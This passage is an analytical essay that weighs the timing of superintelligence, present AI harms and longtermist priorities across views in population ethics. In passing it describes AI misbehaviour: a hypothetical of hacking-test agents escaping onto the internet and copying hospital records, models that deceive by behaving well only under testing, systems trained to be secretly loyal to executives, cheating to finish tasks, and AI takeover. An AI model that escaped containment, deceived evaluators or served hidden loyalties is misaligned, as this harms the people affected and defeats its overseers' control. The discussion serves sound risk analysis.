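The figure of 1,400 years affects the results more than any other. Bostrom considers it conservative because it ignores uploading and further progress against accidents and disease. But nobody has shown that medicine can stop ageing, and a cure might reach only a few people. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the best delay at a 20% initial risk would be about 11 years instead of 0.7. If there were a 10% chance of the full 1,400 years and otherwise no gain, the best delay would be about three years. The case for speed can therefore hold even if large gains in lifespan are doubtful, unless there is almost no chance of them.

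The timing model also overstates how deadly waiting is. A constant yearly risk of 1 in 40 implies that 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number of deaths. Most people's risk is low until they are old. Suppose instead that present ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80 and that everyone would die at 80. People would still have 40 years left on average, but the best delay would rise from 0.7 to about 6 years at a 20% risk, and from 9 to about 14 years at a 50% risk. This correction makes a larger difference than discounting or risk aversion in the earlier table, and it requires no change in whose interests count.

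Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when AI risk would be minimal and most of them would still be alive. He models falls in mortality but does not estimate how likely they are. In his basic formula, a tenfold cut in everyone's current risk of death would raise the best delay at a 20% AI risk from 0.7 years to 24, close to the longtermist's 29. Research on ageing would therefore reduce the conflict between the two views, although discounting would weaken this effect.

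The models also treat death as the worst outcome. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone, and that the maximum tolerable chance of misalignment could then be as high as 100%. This follows only if the survivors would have lives worth living. A regime or an AI system that could stop ageing could also keep people in misery for centuries, and every year of that misery matters on a person-affecting view.

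### What people want besides a long life

The models measure how long and how well people live, but many people also want their children to have children, or want humanity to continue after they die. A person-affecting view can give weight to these wishes because the people who have them already exist. So someone who thinks possible future people don't matter for their own sake may still have to care about them for the sake of present people.

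Bostrom suggests that an old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but the grandchild might prefer an earlier one for the sake of the grandparent, so he expects the two preferences to roughly cancel. Häggström objects that this covers only concern for people alive today and leaves out his own concern for future generations. He also thinks few ordinary people would say they'd accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

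A modest concern for humanity's future changes the result considerably. Suppose present people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity more likely to survive. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait about 11 years, when the risk will be 6%. But a tenth of their life expectancy in the model is 112 years, which is more than most people have ever expected to live, so it's hard to say whether this sacrifice is small or large.

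It is also unclear how strong the concern is. In the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, people's views of extinction depended heavily on how the question was asked. People spend far more on themselves and their families than on distant generations. But the models assume indifference to whether future people exist at all, which is different from caring less about them.

Häggström's other main objection is about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent first. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, which is surprising given his comparison with surgery, where the patient normally decides. Bostrom could reasonably reply that patients need to know the odds before deciding, and that his models help to provide them. A delay would also impose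 a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. Still, the need for consent seems greater before a launch, because a failed launch kills people who might have had decades left, while people who die of old age during a delay die as they would have without superintelligence.

Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning. Suppose people in 1800 had 40 years left on average and were offered a gamble with a 1-in-30 chance that everyone would live for 1,400 years, and otherwise everyone would die at once. The gamble would raise their life expectancy to almost 47 years, so the simple model favours it, but if they had taken it, probably nobody alive today would have existed. A strict defender of the person-affecting stance can answer that our non-existence would have harmed no one, which is consistent but hard to say with much conviction. An easier answer for Bostrom is that the risk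 aversion in his later models is enough to reject the gamble. The example therefore counts against the simple model more than the later ones, although even those would justify a generation in risking human extinction if the odds were good enough for its own members.

People who share Bostrom's premise can welcome much of the paper. If a government blocked a cancer drug for ten years, most of us would say that the patients who died in those years had lost something, even if the delay was justified. Advocates of slower AI development should likewise count the people who will die during the delay. They can do so without accepting a 19% chance of killing everybody, because a person-affecting view supports a delay of several years if it is more cautious, uses more realistic death rates or gives some weight to people's other wishes.

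### Whether a pause would make AI safer

If the risk today is 20%, neither the person-affecting view nor the longtermist view supports a pause that produces no safety progress. The basic formula favours waiting for the sake of present people only if safety work cuts the risk by more than about 9% a year. For a longtermist who assumes a 0.1% background risk, a cut of more than about 0.4% a year is enough.

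Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire:

- It might come too early, so that people saw no benefit and refused to pause again when it mattered.
- Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects.
- Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced much more abruptly when the pause ended.
- A temporary ban might become permanent, or its enforcement might require a dangerously powerful government.

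These dangers are plausible, but none is certain. He also says that a failed campaign for a pause could still increase funding for safety. Several of the dangers should worry longtermists as much as anyone, because a permanent ban on superintelligence or a global police state could destroy much of the future's value.

Bostrom concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards this disclaimer as a convenient way to deny responsibility, because the paper could still influence politicians and AI companies. He thinks Bostrom should answer for publishing this analysis while leaving the one about future generations for later. The disclaimer is accurate, since the models omit future people and the practical effects of a pause. But Bostrom also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and a reader who remembers only that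 sentence will come away with a stronger conclusion than the models support.

Calls to slow frontier AI, the most capable systems under development, differ in how long a delay they want. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban with no end date because they regard disaster as almost certain. Bostrom answers their book at the start of his paper, but his basic formula partly supports them if they are right about the odds. With a 99% initial risk, people alive today should wait about 16 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and about 35 years if it cuts it by 1% a year. If safety work achieved nothing, they should never launch. Someone can therefore favour a very long pause without giving any weight to future generations.

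A short pause just before deployment requires much less agreement about the odds. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors for extra safety work, because this needs no new law and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, well short of the 15-month pause in the example above. A longer pause would require rivals to stop as well. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

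## Present AI harms and the charge of distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement on the website of Gebru's research institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as tools for telling synthetic from real media. But they thought the letter's warnings about "powerful digital minds" came from longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the harms AI already does. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us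 don't have."

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A columnist replied in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) that AI could do great damage to society without killing everyone, and that social media had already done so. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today, and *Big bang, low bar* responds to them. The editors and other critics are concerned about risks such as discrimination by automated systems, fraud, sexual deepfakes, surveillance and job loss.

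### Where the disagreement lies

The table sorts AI harms by who suffers them and by whether they have already begun.

| | People alive now | People not yet alive |
|---|---|---|
| Already under way | A woman whose face someone puts into a sexual deepfake | A child born in 2035 into a surveillance system that a government is building today |
| Possible later | Eight billion people whom AI kills in 2036 | Generations who never exist, or who live under a bad lock-in |

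Population ethics mainly affects how much weight the right-hand column gets. The public dispute is mostly about the two rows, and it would continue even if everyone agreed to count only people alive today.

Suppose that current AI harms will take ten million years of good life from present people over the next decade, and that there is a 0.1% chance of extinction at the end of that decade. In an extinction, present people would lose about 245 billion years, or 245 million in expectation, so extinction is by far the larger problem. But if a new law would halve the current harms, and the same effort on AI safety would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, the law would save five million years and the safety work about 2.5 million. These figures are invented, and small changes to them would change which option saves more years.

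Experts also don't divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Centralised power was chosen by 23.5%, disinformation by 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality by 21.6% each. Cyberattacks and disinformation already harm people and could also contribute to a catastrophe, so it is hard to assign experts who chose them to either camp.

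### The case for putting current harms first

We can observe current harms, measure them and check whether a remedy works. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes software from the company Epic that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital can fix or remove such a tool and count the missed cases again the following year, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk this way.

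Current harms also raise questions of justice that a count of lives leaves out. Discriminatory software often harms people who had no say in its use, while others profit from it. A company whose product discriminates is wronging someone, and its duty to stop does not depend on whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. Curran's contractualism gives a further reason to address current harms, since it heavily discounts the complaint of a person who faces a small risk of catastrophe but not that of a person whom AI is harming now.

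Whoever decides which dangers are serious also influences who gets to deal with them. AI companies look like the natural experts on safety if the main danger is a future superintelligence, but more like the people regulators should be watching if the main danger is what companies do with AI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as generally capable as humans, as partly marketing. It points to a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy groups in the global North have chosen extinction as the most important risk, although the effects of disinformation would be much more serious in the global South.

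This argument makes a strong case for acting on current harms without relying on any claim about the moral status of future people. It is less convincing as a case for neglecting catastrophe. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who had no say in building the system and did not profit from it, so justice counts against taking that risk too. Work to prevent a catastrophe can also begin now, just as remedies for discrimination can, and it would be too late once the catastrophe had happened.

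### Gebru and Torres on longtermist ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a more fundamental criticism. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, as DAIR's *TESCREAL* explains. Most of these movements hope that technology will transform humanity or the universe, while effective altruism tries to find the ways of doing the most good. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the values motivating much of the effort to build AGI go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the same discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people trying to build it. It also argues that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

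The history may explain why some people find these ideas attractive, but it can't show that the ideas are false. The answers to whether AI might kill everyone and whether adding good lives makes the world better don't depend on who first asked. The accountability claim would be just as serious without the history, because a company can say it is protecting humanity while refusing to answer for a discriminatory product.

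Gebru and Torres's best argument, as TIME reports it, is that these ideologies lead people to tolerate almost anything, including poverty and rampant inequality, for a fractionally better chance of a good outcome. The total view can imply this, since even a tiny increase in the chance of a vast future could outweigh almost any hardship today. A longtermist can answer that we may not wrong people to improve the future, though this limits the total view. Another answer is the empirical claim that societies which accept gross injustice are likely to lock in something worse.

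Population ethics does matter here, since someone who gives no weight to contingent people avoids this calculation. But the criticism misses much of the concern about AI, because a person who fears that AI will kill their own children does not need to appeal to future generations. The acronym also groups people who want to build AGI as fast as possible with people who want to ban it. Torres has observed that the two groups imagine more or less the same future, but they oppose each other on the decision that governments now face.

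### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also put current and gradual harms first, but for empirical reasons. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations had to change how they worked. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI and consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. If they are right, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the erosion of democracy matter far more than an AI takeover.

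They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit us or not, and further measurements showed which. The chance of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on events that have not happened yet.

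This distinction is useful, but it isn't a reason to ignore speculative risks. Suppose you are 90% sure that the risk of an AI catastrophe is zero and think there is a 10% chance that it is 20%. Until somebody finds out more, you face a 2% chance of catastrophe, which matters as much as a 2% chance from any other source. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the asteroid's 2% came from measurements and that nobody has comparable data about superintelligence. They also warn that precautions have downsides. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which is one of the harms they fear most.

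Several writers have found limits to the argument. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike any earlier technology. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that slow adoption does not protect us from misuse, because an attacker need not wait for whole organisations to change. A legal scholar in Jotwell, an online journal of reviews, notes that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation. People who reject drastic controls on future systems can therefore support strict rules for current ones.

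### When the test itself does the damage

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident partly because organisations try a system out on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If you sent a robot to get paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, you would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took its goals too literally would therefore fail long before it had the power to cause a disaster.

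But a test can itself go wrong. Suppose a company tests its AI agents' hacking ability by letting them attack a practice network. Someone has configured the network badly, and the agents escape onto the internet and copy a real hospital's patient records.

People who put current harms first could see this as an ordinary case of a company harming others by failing to contain a dangerous product. But it would also be evidence about later danger. Developers test systems to find bad behaviour before it can hurt anyone, and here the test itself would have harmed the patients.

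The example does not support a much stronger conclusion. The company told the agents to hack something, and nothing in the example suggests that the agents were trying to harm humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that engineers learn to make a technology safe from incidents like this. They take a similar view of deception, in which a system behaves well in tests and badly once it has enough power. They accept that leading AI models already show some deceptive behaviour, but they regard it as an engineering problem for developers to deal with before and after release. That reply works as long as the failures stay small enough to learn from.

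### Does talk of extinction draw attention away?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the charge of distraction into two claims. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and the second is that those effects draw attention from current harms. Both claims need evidence. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about extinction, in which case neither caused the other. Even if the talk did attract investment, that would not necessarily reduce attention to discrimination. Technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves are a more plausible source of distraction.

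Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

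Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed their ratings of immediate risks. If the distraction claim were true, the changes should be negative.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
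| Likelihood, from 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, from 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant, though the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 came very close. That fall is the best evidence for distraction, but it did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants. The figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Participants also considered AI both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

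The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about bias or misinformation. But rating every problem nine out of ten doesn't require the choices faced by a legislator with time for one bill or a foundation with $10 million to spend. The participants also read five headlines on one occasion, which is very different from years of news coverage and lobbying. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the result as proof that the distraction claim is false. In University of Zurich news about the study, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

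Later work has not settled what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still calls the matter contested and says that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering them would require comparing grants, legislative agendas and enforcement before and after the warnings of 2023, and estimating what would have happened without those warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor's count of 700 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2024 shows that legislators had not lost interest in AI, but not whether there would have been more or better bills about current harms without the warnings.

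Some evidence also suggests that talk of extinction does not hold public attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has failed to produce lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for their view that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about current harms as well.

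### Could present harms build up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether the two sides are worried about different things. She distinguishes a decisive hypothesis, in which existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event such as a superintelligence taking control, from an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already suggested that existing AI could worsen other known dangers. One expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise thought the top misconception was that catastrophe must come from rogue AI and not from slow structural harms.

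Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, distrust makes cooperation impossible, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system intends or causes the whole disaster.

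Each step is believable, but the last one, from global collapse to permanent collapse, is the hardest to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic showed how fast a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from it. Her scenario also depends heavily on the cyberattack, which is itself a sudden, enormous event. Narayanan and Kapoor object that her account relies heavily on attackers, and they think harms from the ordinary use of AI are serious but unlikely to be existential. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical thresholds and which early signs would show that society was close to one.

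An example with invented figures shows which steps matter to whom. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI badly weakens the world's institutions and, if it does, a 20% chance that a shock causes global collapse. A collapse would kill two billion people and have a 2% chance of being permanent. The risk of collapse is then 10%, and the risk of permanent collapse is 0.2%. Halving the chance that institutions weaken would save 100 million present people in expectation and lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who counts only present people therefore has a very strong reason to act, even if recovery is certain. For a longtermist who expects 10¹⁶ future lives, most of the value of acting depends on the 2% chance that a collapse is permanent, which is the figure with the least evidence behind it.

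The link is also much stronger for some harms than for others, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. Surveillance and concentrated power have the clearest connection, because they could lead directly to a lasting dictatorship without any collapse. A sexual deepfake or an unfair loan decision seriously harms its victim but adds very little to the risk of dictatorship or collapse. It would be wrong to delay action on such harms until someone can connect them to the end of civilisation. An employer that denies a woman a job because of biased software has wronged her even if society remains stable.

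## Causes the two schools share and causes they do not

Work on AI risk can help people alive today, change how many people live later, and change how well they live. All three effects matter under the total view, but only the help to people alive today matters under presentism. Under a wide view with the procreation asymmetry, better lives for later people matter too, and there is reason not to add miserable people but no reason to add happy ones.

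The table rates how strong a reason each view gives for supporting each of ten causes, compared with the other causes in the same column. The ratings are judgements based on the assumptions that dangerous AI could arrive within a few decades and that each kind of work has some chance of succeeding.

| Cause | Total view | Presentism | Wide view with the asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced AI reliably safe | Very strong | Strong, if the danger is near | Strong, mostly to prevent bad futures |
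| Preventing AI-assisted attacks | Strong for attacks that could end civilisation | Strong for any attack that could kill many people | Strong for the same attacks as presentism |
| Independent testing and incident reporting | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Preventing extreme concentration of power | Very strong, if it would last | Strong, if it could happen soon | Very strong, if it would last |
| Recovery after a near-extinction | Strong | Almost none | Almost none |
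| Space governance | Strong | Almost none | Moderate: how well settlers live matters, but not how many there are |
| Welfare of digital minds not yet created | Strong, and favours creating happy ones | None until they exist | Strong, but never requires creating any |
| Avoiding suffering futures | Strong | Almost none | Very strong |
| Faster medical progress | Weak | Very strong | Moderate |
| Fair access to AI's benefits | Weak, unless it spreads power | Strong | Moderate |

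### Where all three views agree

A system that people can correct and switch off is much less likely to kill those alive today, prevent later generations from existing or force its own goals on those generations. People of every view therefore have reason to want advanced AI made reliably safe. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on this problem. The field is still small. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a page by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at probably around 1,000.

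Even if an AI system does exactly what its owners want, a great deal depends on what they want, and the views differ on how much this matters. Replying to Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), MacAskill says he thinks the future could lose a large share of its expected value because people solve the technical problem and then use AI to lock in poor values. The wide view also supports this concern, since later people would live worse lives. Presentism supports it only to the extent that people now alive would suffer.

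Preventing AI-assisted biological attacks is worthwhile even without counting the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year to the United States alone, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

But the schools would concentrate on different attacks. Suppose one programme removes a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, and another removes a 0.001% yearly chance of one that kills everybody. The expected toll among present people is 200,000 a year from the first pandemic and 80,000 from the second, so presentism favours the first programme. With 10¹⁶ possible future people, the total view favours the second by an enormous margin. The wide view favours the first, because it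 doesn't count the absence of future people as a further loss.

A single programme can still attract people from both schools. Pivotal, which runs research fellowships, announced its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship in May 2026. Tobias Häberli, who works there, wrote in the comments on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) that the fellowship was more focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects. He said that longtermist arguments were central for him, but that his colleagues had a range of motives.

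Independent testing and incident reporting help with every other danger, because people can't fix faults they don't know about. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Someone who counts only present people could have set the same threshold. The act doesn't require independent testing, but large developers must disclose how much they use outside evaluators.

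People who hold any of the three views also have reason to prevent extreme concentration of power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes several ways a small group could use AI to take control. A company might train its systems to be secretly loyal to its executives, and an army might later adopt those systems. Or attackers might hack many military AI systems at once. If AI does most of the work, strikes become less effective, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour or taxes has less reason to look after them.

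People alive today could suffer badly under a group that used AI to seize power. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. If a group that seized power with AI entrenched its rule, later generations could suffer for far longer. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for work on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, and a few dozen people working on the problem. 80,000 Hours suggests auditing models for secret loyalties, protecting whistleblowers and giving legislators and auditors access to the best systems. Audits would also help catch an AI system pursuing its own goals.

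This agreement could break down if a few people held all the power but let everyone else live in great comfort, a possibility that 80,000 Hours considers but does not find very persuasive. A presentist who cares only about welfare might accept that outcome. A longtermist would still worry that those few people had fixed the values of every later generation, perhaps with moral mistakes as serious as those of the Romans. Concentrated power could also reduce some dangers, since a sole AI developer would have no rivals to race against. How much that matters depends on whether one mainly fears death in the next few decades or a mediocre future that lasts for millions of years.

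### Causes that depend on future people

Suppose a refuge for rebuilding civilisation costs $1 billion and holds 1,000 people, and there is a 1% chance that everyone outside dies while those inside survive. The refuge saves ten present people in expectation, at a terrible price of $100 million each. If the survivors have an even chance of rebuilding, and 10¹⁶ people would then live, the refuge also gets credit for 50 trillion expected lives under the total view. Under the wide view, it gets no credit for these lives if they would be good, and they count against it if they would be bad on average.

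Some longtermists would also discount the 50 trillion. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill says that if humans died out in a biological catastrophe, another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while Earth was still habitable. Presentists can support plans for a disaster short of extinction. Food stores that would keep two billion people alive after a nuclear war would save present people and help civilisation recover.

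The timing of the benefits matters even more for space governance. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on settling space or claiming its resources, and clauses that make space treaties lapse unless governments renew them. This is urgent because whoever first holds a star system may be able to keep it. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Hutchinson is less sure that early claims would last, because later, faster probes might overtake the first ones.

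Almost nobody alive today would live in these settlements unless medicine greatly extended their lives. Under presentism, the rules therefore matter little, except where control of space would give one country power over everyone on Earth. Under the wide view, it matters how settlers would live but not how many there would be. If a treaty left half of the habitable places in the galaxy permanently empty, that might count as losing half the future under the total view but as no loss under the wide view.

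If software can be conscious, digital minds are an especially clear case of contingent people, because a company would decide whether they exist, how many copies to run and what their lives are like. Redesigning a system might replace one mind with another instead of improving anyone's life, so the non-identity problem could arise with every new version. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, developed an early model in 2025 for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, drawing on several theories of consciousness. It also made what it calls the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds there could be by 2050. Many people alive today could still be alive then, so these minds may be our contemporaries as well as future people.

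Presentism has odd implications for digital minds. The possible suffering of a billion conscious copies doesn't count until a company switches them on. It then counts as much as anyone's, and switching them off might mean killing a billion present people. A sensible presentist would probably want rules in advance, if only to spare existing humans that conflict, but the minds' own interests provide no reason for the rules until the minds exist.

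The total view and the wide view both support setting rules for digital minds in advance, but they can imply opposite rules. Suppose a company can run either one billion minds at welfare level 50 or 20 billion different minds at level 5. On the total view, the larger group is better because it has 100 billion units of welfare rather than 50 billion. On the wide view, one billion members of the larger group are compared with the smaller group, which gives a loss of 45 billion units. The other 19 billion have good lives, but these add nothing on this view, so the smaller group is better. Protecting digital minds could therefore mean running as many minds with decent lives as possible or only a few with excellent lives.

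The two schools disagree in a similar way about suffering. One project might replace a 1% chance of an empty future with a 1% chance that 10¹⁵ people live at level 50. Another might replace a 1% chance that 10¹⁴ people live at −50 with a 1% chance of an empty future. On the total view, the project that adds happy lives is ten times as valuable as the other. On the wide view with the asymmetry, only the project that prevents misery gives us a reason to act. On presentism, neither does, unless present people would live in the bad future or care about it.

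This difference may be smaller in practice. Hutchinson thinks the best arguments for expecting suffering on a vast scale are about badly aligned AI rather than human rulers. If so, ordinary AI safety research also reduces the risk of extreme suffering, although researchers who put suffering first might choose different problems within it.

### Causes that mainly help people alive now

Suppose AI brings a cure forward by one year and so prevents a million deaths. Presentism counts this as a great success. The total view also counts it as good, but everyone born later would have had the cure anyway. With 10¹⁶ possible future people, preventing those million deaths is worth no more than raising the chance of a long future by one in ten billion.

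On the wide view, saving the million lives matters as much as saving a million present people from extinction. But preventing a bad regime that would lower the welfare of 10¹⁶ later people matters far more, so the wide view also ranks faster medicine below work to prevent lasting bad futures.

Medical research and AI safety don't have to compete. A programme that uses narrow AI tools to find antibiotics could save people alive today without much effect on catastrophic risk. The two schools disagree when medical progress depends on releasing a more dangerous general system sooner.

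Fair access has two different purposes. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, as 80,000 Hours notes, and cheap AI doctors or tutors could help them within a few years. Presentists have strong reasons to pay for this, and stronger ones if they are especially concerned for the worst off. Longtermists have more reason to care whether courts, legislatures, journalists and smaller countries have access to the most capable systems, because that affects who can resist a seizure of power. A policy could easily achieve one purpose without the other. Free tutoring software for every child would not change who controls frontier AI, and giving a few auditors access to an unreleased model would not directly help poor families.

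Wider access can also help attackers, which makes it a difficult cause for both schools. Presentists must weigh better health and education against the deaths that misuse could cause. Longtermists' judgment depends more on whether spreading power or containing dangerous technology better protects the future.

### The shift away from extinction

Longtermists have recently moved towards causes that don't depend on preventing extinction. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its most pressing problem since 2016, but its main article on the subject used to be about systems that develop goals of their own. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) put AI-enabled power grabs near the top and gave more prominence to digital minds, suffering on a vast scale and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles. 80,000 Hours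 thought that power grabs might be even more important to work on than AI takeover, because so few people were working on them, but said that they might also turn out to be less pressing than it believed.

Hutchinson gives three changes in the world that could justify the shift:

- Alignment looks more promising than some people expected ten years ago. Current systems understand vague human requests quite well, and when they misbehave, their aims are often recognisable, such as cheating to finish a task.
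- AI has improved continuously and fairly fast. This gives ambitious people time to plan how to control it, but may not give governments time to adapt.
- The US federal government is unusually hostile to AI safety laws and respects the separation of powers less than she would have expected.

MacAskill replies that if AI disempowers humanity, the human species will probably survive, and AI will spread to the stars almost whatever happens. He therefore sees AI safety as mainly about who guides the long-term future. He gives a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. Even if the more likely event changed that value by only 5%, the expected change would be 2.5% of the future's value, which is more than the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing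 everything. We may not know how to change that value for the better, and he accepts that this lowers his figure somewhat.

He also reported a survey of sixteen people at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, who ranked nine causes by where they would send a very capable person. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on how people reason and cooperate tied for third with governance after human-level AI, and biological risk came fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. He estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities nonetheless still put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme power concentration.

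Hutchinson is unsure how far to follow the trend. She thinks the effects of most attempts to change the distant future fade within years or centuries, while preventing extinction looks more likely to have a permanent effect. She also suspects that social pressures explain part of the shift. The turmoil on OpenAI's board drew attention to the danger of powerful AI companies, and far more people will join a campaign against concentrated power than one against extinction. Häberli says people in effective altruism were unusually focused on extinction two or three years earlier, and he remembers more discussion of good long-term futures a decade ago. If he is right, part of the shift is a return to older interests.

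Hutchinson acknowledges that saving humanity this decade has no permanent effect if humanity dies out a few decades later. In the discussion, Ben Millwood points out that people usually expect space settlement to end this danger by spreading humanity too widely for one disaster to kill everyone. But settlement might preserve political systems and values in the same way. Anyone who relies on settlement to make survival permanent therefore needs a reason to think bad institutions would not also last.

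The shift brings the schools closer on power concentration. Someone who counts only present people has good reason to fear a dictatorship in 2035, and someone with a wide person-affecting view can object to the worse lives of everyone born under it. Longtermists who work on this problem no longer need to persuade either of them that creating a happy person is better than creating no one.

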